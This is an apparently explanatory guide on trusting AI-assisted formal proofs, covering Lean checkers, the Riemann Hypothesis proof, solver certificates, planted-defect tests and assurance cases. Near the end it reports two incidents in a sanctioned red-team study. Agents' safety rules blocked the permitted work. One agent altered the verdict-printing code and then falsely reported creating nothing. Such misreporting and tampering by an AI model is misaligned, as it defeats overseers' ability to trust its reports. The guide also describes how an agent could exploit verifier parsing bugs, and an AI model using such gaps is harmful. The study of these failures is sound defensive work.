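Nanoda is valuable because Chris Bailey wrote it separately from Lean's official kernel. It also checks Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, almost twice as fast as that kernel. In an online discussion of the speed difference (Hanson, Bailey and Breitner, 2026), Bailey attributes it mainly to nanoda having only one job, which lets it use simpler data structures.

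The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs checkers on a shared set of tests. Its page *Checker "kiota"* gives the results for a new checker, written from scratch in Rust rather than adapted from nanoda. Kiota gave no wrong answers and accepted all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. It declined a few tests, meaning it gave no verdict on them, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. The Arena is good at showing whether a checker repeats a known mistake, but it can't reveal a bug that no test covers.

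A proof about the checker can rule out bugs that nobody has thought of testing. Three of the checkers have such proofs, with different limits:

| Checker | What is proved | Relative to what |
|---|---|---|
| lean4lean | That parts of the checker are correct | A formal description of Lean's logic |
| con-leche | That it can't accept a false proof | Set theory |
| con-ron | That it can't accept a false proof | Set theory |

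*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean and gives a formal description of Lean's logic. Work on proving that the checker follows Lean's rules exposed one soundness bug, which is no longer in the code. But a partial proof can leave other parts of the checker unprotected, and the July failure in the copied treatment of data types shows why that matters. Such a proof also assumes that Lean's rules are sound, so ruling out a contradiction in them would need a different argument.

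The proofs for con-leche and con-ron go further, because they are relative to *set theory*, the theory of collections on which mathematicians base most of their subject. If either checker, as described in its proof, accepted a false theorem, set theory would contain a contradiction. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already accept set theory, so for them the proofs add no new assumption about logic.

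Users compile con-leche with Lean, so its trusted base includes Lean's compiler and runtime, as lean-zip's does. An assessor should also ask which proof assistant checked con-leche's own soundness proof. If it was Lean, a bug in Lean's kernel could in principle have caused Lean to accept a mistake in that proof, but the mistake would matter only if it affected the proof being examined.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

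On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where the *zeta function*, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and that Alpöge himself doesn't fully understand some of its methods. There was no conventional paper for other mathematicians to read, so trust in the proof depended almost entirely on the machine checks.

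The next day, the Lean developers and users published a joint statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that they have full confidence in the proof and applies four criteria from Xena's blog post, which had appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement:

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined |
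| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file |
| The code proves that statement | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

The statement is short enough to read here. In words, Mathlib's definition says:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

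The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so the definition excludes this point explicitly.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides most of the detailed evidence for the other criteria. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules without an error and replayed every one through Lean's kernel. The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. He also found that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function.

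Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which included the July repairs to the kernel but still had the string bug that Trail of Bits found. That bug can't have affected this proof, because it affects only theorems that rely on compiled evaluation, and the list of axioms shows that this one doesn't.

The export fills about 62 gigabytes and contains data only, so no code in it could interfere with a checker. The independent checkers produced these results on 20 November:

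| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | The full export | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | The full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-leche, comparison mode | The five statements against the trusted file | All five matched |
| lean4lean | The compiled files, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | The full export | Declined |

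Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, and it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one kind of data type it uses. But the joint statement a day later lists con-ron among the checkers that examined the proof, presumably in a newer version.

There is a similar discrepancy about Lean's official kernel. The joint statement says the kernel had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says Sutherland's own run was still unfinished on 22 November. The statement may refer to somebody else's run. The discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every module in the replay and two other checkers had accepted the export.

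Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the same company as the model that had found the proof. This would be a serious weakness if his page were the only evidence, but he published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, so anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche without using AI. Dozens of people also obtained the same export, so it is very unlikely that his copy differed from everyone else's.

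After all these checks, a reader still has to trust:

- the people who examined Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis and the definitions beneath it, including that of the zeta function;
- set theory, or Lean's own logic if the reader doesn't accept con-leche's soundness proof;
- the checkers, the compilers that built them, and the computers that ran them, although an error would have to get past nanoda, con-leche and Lean's kernel at once;
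- the export program, but only to copy the statement correctly. If it had garbled the proof, a sound checker could still accept only a valid proof of the exported statement.

Alpöge and Claude are not on the list. Neither is the claim that the proof's ideas make sense to anyone.

The case was also unusually easy in that its statement was already in Mathlib. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 further lines, according to Xena. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups among them. Even if the same set of kernels accepted that proof, the first criterion would still be unsettled.

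A proof can fail the third criterion without any bug or deceit. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

The Riemann result is also limited in scope, since it includes a generalised version of the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

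### Whether a kernel only moves the trust elsewhere

Every check in this section adds something new to trust. Comparator protects against hostile code, but the user then has to trust its sandbox. An independent checker protects against kernel bugs but has bugs of its own. Lean's manual lists what the user must still trust after its strictest procedure: the logic, the kernel, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the person who wrote the trusted statement. Hindustan Times acknowledges that using one computer to check another sounds circular, but answers that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is a good answer for accidental errors, but the Collatz proof was accepted because of two different bugs.

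In the postmortem that skybrian quotes, the developers reply that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have stopped it. The Lean Language Reference also says that some kernel bugs affect comparator, and it recommends using an external checker alongside it. The verified checkers are a stronger reply because they protect against bugs that nobody has found yet.

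I think the developers have the better of this argument for the validity of the proof, with the reservation about searches. 

Re-checking still requires trust, but in a few much smaller programs that many people use and test, rather than in 17 million lines that nobody can read. The same programs are used for every proof, so fixing a bug in one benefits everyone.

Another objection is that a formal proof may not match the written one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine the common practice of having an AI system translate a written proof into Lean. If Lean rejects a step, the system can replace it with a different one that Lean accepts, and the formal proof then doesn't verify the original step. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond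 to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts.

If the formal statement is right and the kernel is sound, the Lean theorem holds even if the written argument is wrong. But a reader who wants to use a method from the written proof can't rely on the Lean check. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has begun to draft an explanation of the Riemann proof, and people will have to check that in the ordinary way too.

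Another kernel bug may be found after the assessment, so the assessor should keep the exported proof, the trusted statement and a record of every checker's version. Running a repaired checker on the same export then shows whether the proof depended on the bug. For the Riemann Hypothesis, con-leche can do this within minutes.

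## Re-check a verdict that comes from a solver

Dafny and Verus translate a program and its specification into logical questions, called *queries*, and pass them to a solver such as Z3 or cvc5. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, the verifier reports "verified". These tools don't build a proof for a kernel to check, so an assessor who receives this verdict usually has no proof to re-check. The assessor has to obtain one from a solver or test how easily the tools accept a false claim.

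### From a program to a query

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus function that returns a number at least as large as every item in a list. The function stores a value, ub, and replaces it whenever it finds a larger item. The programmer supplies the invariant that ub is at least as large as every item so far. Verus then has to prove, in separate queries, that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it gives the right result at the end.

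For the second one, Verus asks the solver for a situation in which all of the following are true:

1. ub is at least as large as every item before position i.
2. The new ub is the larger of ub and item i.
3. Some item up to and including position i is larger than the new ub.

Line 3 is the opposite of what the programmer wants, so a situation that fits all three lines would show that a pass can break the invariant. No such situation exists, because every item before position i is at most ub, and so at most the new ub, and item i is also at most the new ub. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", and Verus counts the query as proved.

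Suppose the programmer types "<" instead of ">", so the function keeps the smaller number. The list [5, 3] breaks the invariant, because ub falls from 5 to 3 at the second item. If the solver reports this example, anyone can check it by hand. But an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to check, and the real query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds general facts about lists and other data.

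The solver and the translation therefore belong to the trusted base, and both are large programs. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, and say that program verifiers don't check the proofs that some solvers can produce. If the solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", the verifier can wrongly report "verified", whereas a wrong "satisfiable" only wastes the programmer's time.

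Re-running the verifier is a weaker test than it seems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that renaming a variable or reordering some statements can make a successful proof fail or time out. Amazon Web Services has seen verified Dafny code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. So a failed re-run is not evidence that the claim is false, and a successful one may repeat the same solver bug. The assessor should save the queries, the solver's version and its options so that a second solver can check exactly the same queries.

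### A certificate for four clauses

The simplest solvers, called SAT solvers, deal only with variables that are true or false. Their input is a list of *clauses*, each of which offers alternatives:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four possible combinations of values breaks one clause. With 100 variables there would be 2^100 combinations, far too many to list, so a solver writes a certificate instead. Philipp uses these four clauses to explain the LRAT format, in which every new clause comes with a *hint* that names the earlier clauses the checker needs, in order:

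| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which breaks clause 2. So x must be true. |
| 6 | The empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Takes x as true from clause 5. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which breaks clause 4. |

The *empty clause* has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. A certificate that reaches it has therefore shown a contradiction. If the hint for step 5 were "1, 3", the checker would again assume x is false and get y from clause 1. Clause 3 would then be satisfied rather than violated, so the checker would reject the step.

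The checker never searches, so it can be small enough to prove correct. SAT researchers routinely use certificates. Their annual competition has required them in its tracks for unsatisfiable problems since 2013, and SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) extended the rule to everyone in the main track. Certificates also work for solvers that run on many computers at once. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces a formally verified checker that follows such a solver while it runs and takes less than 20% longer than an unverified checker.

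### What a verified checker proves

The theorem for one of Philipp's LRAT checkers says, in words:

> If the checker accepts, the input file contains a formula that no values can satisfy.

The theorem doesn't cover rejections, so a checker that rejects a valid certificate is still sound but confirms fewer results. Philipp points out that a sabotaged checker could also satisfy the theorem while rejecting valid proofs on a secret signal or sending a copy of its input to someone else.

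The theorem mentions the input file because a valid certificate can prove something about a different problem. Philipp found this fault in Sundance, the new solver that Shah and colleagues describe. Solvers let a user assume something temporarily and then withdraw it. In one test, the input assumed that x is 1, withdrew this, and then assumed that x is 2. The input was satisfiable, since x could be 2, but Sundance kept the first assumption. It answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a certificate showing that x can't be both 1 and 2. A verified checker accepted the certificate because it was correct for the problem that Sundance had written out. The checker, or another trusted program, therefore has to read the original query and compare it with the certificate's starting assumptions.

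### How often solvers are wrong

Verifiers need *SMT solvers*, which also handle numbers, lists and other data, and these are much harder to get right. Two recent fuzzing studies tested Z3 and cvc5:

| Study | Confirmed bugs in Z3 | Confirmed bugs in cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Once4All* (2025) | 25 | 18 |
| *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) | 18 | 19 |

Most of these bugs don't threaten a proof. Of the 43 reported in *Once4All*, 35 were crashes and only four were soundness bugs, three of them in Z3. Even a soundness bug can be a wrong answer in either direction. In the *Typed Template Fuzzing* example, Z3 wrongly answered "satisfiable" for a formula with a cosine, a mistake that could make a proof fail but could not complete a false one. The totals therefore overstate the danger to someone who relies on a "verified" result. But three of the Z3 bugs reported in *Once4All* had been there for more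 than six years, so long use doesn't guarantee that users will find a bug.

On ordinary problems the record is much better. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports no wrong answers from specially tuned versions of cvc5 on 78,844 competition problems. That is reassuring, although the right answers to some competition problems are unknown. The SMT-COMP 2026 rules count an answer to such a problem as correct unless solvers with a clean record disagree about it (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

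A programmer who isn't trying to trick the solver will rarely hit one of these bugs, because fuzzers look for them with strange formulas, while a verifier keeps sending the same few kinds. An AI agent that keeps changing a program until the verifier accepts it is more likely to hit one, because each change also alters the queries sent to the solver.

### Solvers that produce proofs

A certificate for an SMT solver has to justify each step about numbers or lists as well as the true-or-false reasoning. Several solvers can write one, but none covers everything a verifier needs:

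- Z3 has its own proof format, which leaves out detail and doesn't cover all of its features, according to Shah and colleagues.
- cvc5 supports several formats. In the tests for *Lean-SMT* (2025), the checker Ethos verified 98% of cvc5's proofs. Some proofs contain *holes*, steps that the solver asserts without justification. According to cvc5's *Proof format*, one of the formats also treats some operators differently from the SMT-LIB standard, the common language for queries.
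- SMTInterpol checks nearly all its own answers before it reports them (SMTInterpol (2026) excepts only "satisfiable" results for one class of formulas), but it solved less than a fifth of the Verus queries that Shah and colleagues tried.
- Sundance writes a proof for every "unsatisfiable" and has only 13,612 lines of code. Its checker can call other SMT solvers to confirm the steps about numbers and data, in which case those solvers remain in the trusted base, though for much smaller questions.

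Proofs are also expensive to produce. Shah and colleagues gave the solvers 60 seconds for each query from three verifiers:

| Solver | Verus | Dafny | F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 without proofs | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Z3 with proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
| cvc5 with proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Sundance with proofs | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

The comparison favours Z3, because every query came from a project already verified with Z3. It also leaves out queries with features that Sundance doesn't support. Still, an assessor who switches on proofs for a Dafny project could lose about a third of the results.

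Competitions give developers little reason to improve the proofs their solvers produce. SMT-COMP 2026 had five tracks, none of them for proofs. In one track, solvers had to identify which assumptions were enough for a contradiction, and the organisers checked each answer by having other solvers vote on it.

The proof assistant Isabelle can now independently check proofs from the solver cvc5, thanks to work by Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues. *Formalization of a Proof Calculus for Incremental Linearization* (Mascarenhas, Khan and colleagues, 2026) formalises some of cvc5's rules for multiplication and functions such as sine.

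### Philipp's AI-written checkers

Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* goes furthest in removing the solver from the trusted base, using checkers written by AI. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. Agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, including 44,653 lines for Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and no human reviewed the code or the proofs.

For each kind of certificate, agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle, a proof that a checker following it is sound, and a slow *reference checker* that Isabelle generated from the definitions. Other agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. They also changed Z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable". If Z3 can't justify a step, it writes a hole, which always fails the check. A query counts as certified only if both checkers accept the certificate.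 (Queries about individual bits go through a separate process in Isabelle, which has only one checker.)

Verus verified the fast checkers, but Verus relies on Z3, so the reasoning is circular. To address this, Philipp collected the queries from that verification and certified them too. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus or Z3, so they could still catch a Z3 bug that led Verus to accept a faulty fast checker.

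Each *crate* in this table is a package of Rust code. ASP is answer-set programming, a rule-based method that people use, for example, to search for attacks on a security protocol:

| Verified code | Queries certified | Time for Verus | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASP checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example crates | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
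| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

Every query passed, and certifying them all took about as long as verifying the code. But about 95% of the queries come from the project's own checkers, and the examples are the project's own too. Philipp says the result doesn't estimate coverage for other Verus code. Both ASP checkers also accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs of the solver clingo.

A certificate shows that a query has no solution, but the query may not correctly express the program's specification. Another program, the *validator*, therefore recomputes the last step of Verus's translation and compares the result with the query that Z3 received. This comparison also passed for all 3,726 queries.

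### What remains in the trusted base

Each part of the project has a manifest, a list of everything that a user still has to trust. A tool compares the bypasses in the code with the list and fails if they differ. In outline:

| Still trusted | No longer trusted |
|---|---|
| Isabelle's kernel and code generator | Z3, for every certified query |
| The compilers | The SAT and ASP solvers |
| Verus's first translation steps and its standard library | The last step of Verus's translation |
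| The parsers that read the input | The certificates |
| The specifications | The agents' code and proofs for the verified parts |
| The code that prints the verdict | The agents' own tests and reports |
| The tools that protect the specifications | |

The trusted specifications have 2,546 lines in Isabelle and another 2,538 in the versions that Verus uses. That is a lot to read, but far less than the code of Z3.

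Verus's first translation steps are a weakness. Philipp knows of three bugs in those steps, all present in the version the project used, that let someone verify a false statement without any bypass. Z3 answers the resulting query correctly, so the query passes both certification and validation. The checkers' own code doesn't use the language features involved, but other programs might. This kind of fault has to be caught by testing the verifier on programs whose claims are false, because checking the solver more strictly doesn't help.

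### Failed reviews and deliberate errors

The validator depends on a formal description of Verus's intermediate language. Agents reviewed this description six times before Philipp accepted it, and it failed four of the reviews, even though the validator had reported complete success in every round. In the fourth review, an agent wrote a symbol that two parts of the system read differently, which allowed a false query to be both certified and validated. The project now compares how the two parts read a million generated inputs and a million altered ones, and they agree on all of them.

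Agents also made 500 mutations of the verified code and ran Verus on each. Eight of the altered programs didn't compile. Verus rejected 396 of the other 492, or 80.5%. An agent sorted the 96 survivors by cause:

| Why Verus still accepted the altered code | Number |
|---|---|
| It only rejected more certificates | 32 |
| It only affected a reader whose output another part checks | 25 |
| An example function had a weak specification or none | 19 |
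| It did the same as the original | 10 |
| It changed how the program reports its verdict | 5 |
| It changed a starting value that the specification leaves open | 5 |

Only the five that changed how the verdict was reported revealed a serious gap. One altered checker had two exit commands swapped, so it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Verus accepted it because the specification didn't cover the printing. Philipp extended the proof to the point where the program calls the printing code, and Verus then rejected all 23 changes of this type.

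In a similar check, the agents' tests for the parser of queries about bits and floating-point numbers missed 15 of 18 altered versions. Three of those 15 could have led to false results, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18.

### Defects in other people's tools

By comparing the verified checkers with existing tools, and solvers with one another, the project found wrong results in widely used programs:

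| Program | Fault | Situation on 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check, part of drat-trim | Accepts an empty clause with no hints | Somebody had already reported it and proposed a repair |
| drat-trim, a proof checker | Reads −010 as −8 | No reply |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0, a proof checker | Misuses a clause that is always true | The development version doesn't have the fault |
| Z3 | Wrong answers about finite sets and division | Three reports closed, two with a repair |
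| clasp, the solver inside clingo | Reports "no solution" or "best solution" wrongly | Repaired |
| Boolector and Bitwuzla | Misread local names | Repaired in Bitwuzla; Boolector is no longer maintained |
| Sundance | Ignores withdrawn assumptions | Repair planned |

A reader can check the fault with finite sets. The query asks for a set B that lies inside {0, 1, 2, 3} and contains 0, such that B combined with itself has four members. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but Z3, with its default settings, returns "unsatisfiable". Two of the other Z3 faults appear only with unusual settings. None of the SMT solver faults affects the kinds of query the project certifies, which supports the view that ordinary verification rarely triggers them. The faults in checkers are more worrying, because people run a checker when they don't trust the solver.

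### Planted defects before and after repairs

Philipp's planted defects fared very differently against the verified parts of the process and against its safeguards:

| Planted defect | Number | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False LRAT certificate | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Fault in the last translation step | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Attack on the safeguards for specifications, proofs, tests and printed verdicts | 17 | 14 | 0 |

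All 14 acceptances came from ordinary scripts and rules that nobody had verified. One hidden bypass was in a file whose type the search tool ignored, and another got through because its author had split it over two lines.

After the first repair to the printing code, a reviewer from outside the project found two more ways to make a checker print a false "verified". The repair blocked neither, so Philipp had to extend it.

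The study also needs outside confirmation. It has one author, and agents from a single model family wrote the code, the tests and most of the reviews, so the agents may all miss the same errors. No human read the parsers, and a parser bug can turn a correct proof into a proof about the wrong input. Philipp compared most of the parsers with a second version, but the one for bits and floating-point numbers has none. The certificates are better evidence because anyone can rerun the checkers on them.

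### A test with false claims

An assessor can adapt the planting method to any verifier, including one that produces no certificates:

1. Write false claims of every kind that the process is supposed to stop.
2. Confirm that each is false without using the tools under test.
3. Mix them with true claims and send them all through the same process as the real results. The true claims show whether the process can accept anything at all.
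4. Count the false claims that it accepts, using the tools' own output. (Philipp twice misread a rejection as a success by taking the exit status from the wrong command.)

The second step matters because a claim that someone meant to be false may turn out to be true:

| False claim | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|
| A satisfiable query with a certificate of unsatisfiability | Put the satisfying values into the query |
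| A valid certificate attached to a different query | Do the same for the query it is attached to |
| A program with a planted bug | Run it on an input for which the result breaks the specification |
| A proof with a hidden assumption | Remove the assumption, confirm that the proof fails, and find an input that breaks the claim |
| A specification that somebody weakened after approval | Find a wrong output that only the new version allows |
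| A rejected proof that the printing code reports as verified | Run an unaltered checker on the same proof |

Suppose the process accepts none of 300 false claims. If it accepted a fraction p of such claims on average, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. For p = 1% that is

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

So a rate of 1% or more would give such a clean result less than one time in 20, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. For other numbers of claims, 3 divided by the number is a good approximation unless the number is very small:

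| False claims, none accepted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,200 | 0.09% |

Philipp's five false certificates would therefore be very weak evidence on their own. The soundness proof is much stronger evidence, and the two LRAT checkers also rejected about 3,200 bad proofs in another test. If an assessor divides 300 claims equally among six kinds, the bound for each kind is 5.8%, not 1%.

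The bound applies only if future errors resemble the planted ones. Three hundred copies of one false program that differ only in their variable names are closer to one test than to 300. If the process accepts a planted claim, the assessor should have the fault repaired and start again with new claims, since the old ones no longer give a fair estimate.

### Why the bound fails against a search

An agent that looks for gaps keeps trying until something works, and can then use the same trick every time, so its errors aren't random.

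A clean test can miss the fault in how drat-trim reads numbers with leading zeros. An assessor could plant 300 false certificates, see drat-trim reject all of them, and report a bound of 1%, but the test would have missed the fault if none of the formulas had such a number. An agent that discovered the fault and could choose how to write the formula could use a leading zero to make drat-trim read variable 10 as variable 8 whenever it needed a contradiction.

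Philipp first planned to have AI agents attack the process freely, which would have tested this directly. The agents' safety rules blocked most of the work, so the project used a fixed list of defects instead. Before it was stopped, one agent changed the code that prints the verdict, but stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

A soundness proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every certificate, including those nobody has thought of. The planted claims are most useful for the parts no such proof covers, such as the parsers, the first translation steps and the printed verdict. For those parts, the assessor should also pay somebody outside the project to try to get a false claim accepted, and should not quote the 1% bound for an agent that can keep trying.

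## Write the assurance argument

After all these checks, an assessor may have a proof accepted by two kernels, forty days of measurements and a list of axioms. None of these alone shows that the system does what the user wanted. In an *assurance argument*, the assessor explains how the evidence supports that claim and states the remaining doubts.

Engineers usually call the complete document an *assurance case* or *safety case*. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), various regulators promote the use of such cases to support certification.

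### The parts of an argument

| Part | Meaning | Example for the office lift |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that something has a property | The doors are never open while the cabin moves |
| Argument | The reason why lower claims or evidence support a claim | The model has this property, and the model covers the lift |
| Evidence | A document or observation | The verifier's output for all 60 states |
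| Context | What the claim is about and where it applies | This lift, with its present motor and doors |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | The door sensor works |
| Defeater | A stated reason why the argument might fail | The sensor reports half a second late |

Most engineers draw these parts as a tree with the main claim at the top. In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), claims are called "goals" and evidence is called "solutions". A "strategy" may sit between them. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) explains that a strategy groups claims and evidence into strands but makes no substantive claim itself. The current version of the notation, in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), also supports dialectic arguments, in which one part of the diagram challenges another.

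*Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE) has only the three parts in its name. UK MOD's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees, which are closely related to CAE, as a simplified version of GSN. A table works just as well for an argument with only a few claims.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

People who argue for their own system tend to look for evidence that supports it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby saw traditional assurance cases struggle with new problems, such as autonomous systems driven by machine learning, and set out a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The method keeps the tree of claims but requires people to search systematically for defeaters and record the response to each one.

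Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give the rules. Anyone may attach a doubt to any part of the tree, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody then has to investigate it, with one of three results:

- **Refuted.** The doubt was unfounded. It stays in the file with the answer, so the next reader who has the same worry can find it.
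- **Sustained.** The doubt was right, and the developers have to change the argument, and possibly the system.
- **Accepted.** The doubt was right, but the risk is small enough to live with. The argument then lists it as a residual risk.

A claim counts as true only if every claim directly below it does. A single open doubt therefore leaves the top claim unsupported, however good the rest of the evidence is.

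The word "sound" has yet another meaning here. Bloomfield and colleagues call an assurance argument *valid* if its parts fit together, and *sound* if people also have good reason to believe each step. Their software can check validity, but only people can judge whether the reasons for believing each step are good.

Some engineers prefer *eliminative argumentation*, in which the whole argument consists of refuting every reason the top claim could be false. Assurance 2.0 also supports this approach. Both are good ways to record doubts, but neither can guarantee that anyone has thought of the important ones.

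### Five subclaims for an AI-assisted proof

The top claim is that the system does what the user wanted, in the stated context. With A, M, P and K as in the full form of a verified claim, it rests on five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Acceptable evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification:** P expresses what the user wanted | Review by somebody who knows the purpose, with examples of right and wrong results | A result that P allows and the user would reject |
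| **Model:** M covers everything the system can do, and A holds where it operates | A simulation proof for the formal parts, with tests and measurements for the physical ones | One observed behaviour that M or A excludes |
| **Proof:** the checked artefact proves that M satisfies P under A, with no further assumptions | A comparison with the saved statement, and a complete list of axioms and assumptions | A bypass, or a proof of some other statement |
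| **Checker:** everything K accepts is true | A soundness proof, or a second checker that other people wrote | A false statement that K accepts |
| **Tampering:** the AI system could not alter the specification, the checker or the verdict | A repeat run from clean copies, on a machine the AI system can't reach | A file in that run that the AI system could have changed |

If nobody tampered with the verdict, the checker accepted the artefact. If the checker is sound, the statement it accepted is true. The proof subclaim identifies that statement as "M satisfies P under A". The model subclaim extends the result to the system, and the specification subclaim connects it to what the user wanted. The top claim follows only if all five subclaims hold.

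Assurance 2.0 calls reusable templates of this kind "theories", according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Templates save work, but they also make it easy to copy outdated evidence into a new argument, so every item of evidence needs a date and a version.

The five subclaims rest on different kinds of evidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes mathematical proof, data, the recorded decision of an authorised person, and engineering judgement backed by reviews or tests. Only a proof settles a claim, while the other three support it. Tan also points out that approving a formal specification is a recorded act and doesn't prove that the specification captures the requirement. A signature under the first subclaim therefore shows who accepted P, but the reviewer's examples are better evidence that P is right.

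Tan tried a similar method on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, dividing the analysis into 17 units of work. An AI system wrote the program that generates the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable. But such calculations divide the part into a mesh of small pieces, and the evidence that the mesh was fine enough did not meet the standard Tan had set in advance. He therefore referred the stress results to engineering judgement instead of counting them as passes.

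This is one case, run by the method's own author, and Tan doesn't claim that the part is safe. But it illustrates the good habit of deciding what evidence is needed before seeing the results, which makes assessors less likely to be swayed by an impressive number.

### The argument for the heating controller

In the heating controller's model, x becomes 0.5x + w each minute, |x| is at most 1 at the start, and |w| is at most 1. The proof uses the invariant that |x| is at most 2. The top claim is that the room never gets more than 2.5 degrees too warm or too cold. With invented evidence, the argument might look like this:

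| Subclaim | Evidence | Event that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The building's owner chose the limit and confirmed that P forbids a room 3 degrees too warm and a room 3 degrees too cold | A new tenant needs a limit of 1.5 degrees |
| Model | In 40 winter days of readings, the largest calculated disturbance was 0.88 | A calculated disturbance above 0.925 |
| Proof | The proved statement matches the saved copy, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms | Somebody finds an assumption that isn't on the list |
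| Checker | Lean's kernel and nanoda both accept the proof | A newly discovered bug that could affect this proof |
| Tampering | The engineer repeated the check on a machine that the AI system had never used | The AI system turns out to have had write access to the saved copy |

The cold room example is included because a specification that limited x instead of |x| would allow the room to freeze.

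The threshold of 0.925 comes from the accuracy of the thermometer. The engineer calculates each disturbance as the new reading minus half the old one, so if each reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 degrees, the calculated w may be wrong by up to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. The real disturbance behind the 0.88 was therefore at most 0.955, which is within the bound of 1. Above 0.925, the engineer can no longer rule out a real disturbance greater than 1, so the claim lapses, even though the room may still be comfortable. Since the limit holds for disturbances up to 1.25, a new proof with a larger bound may restore the claim.

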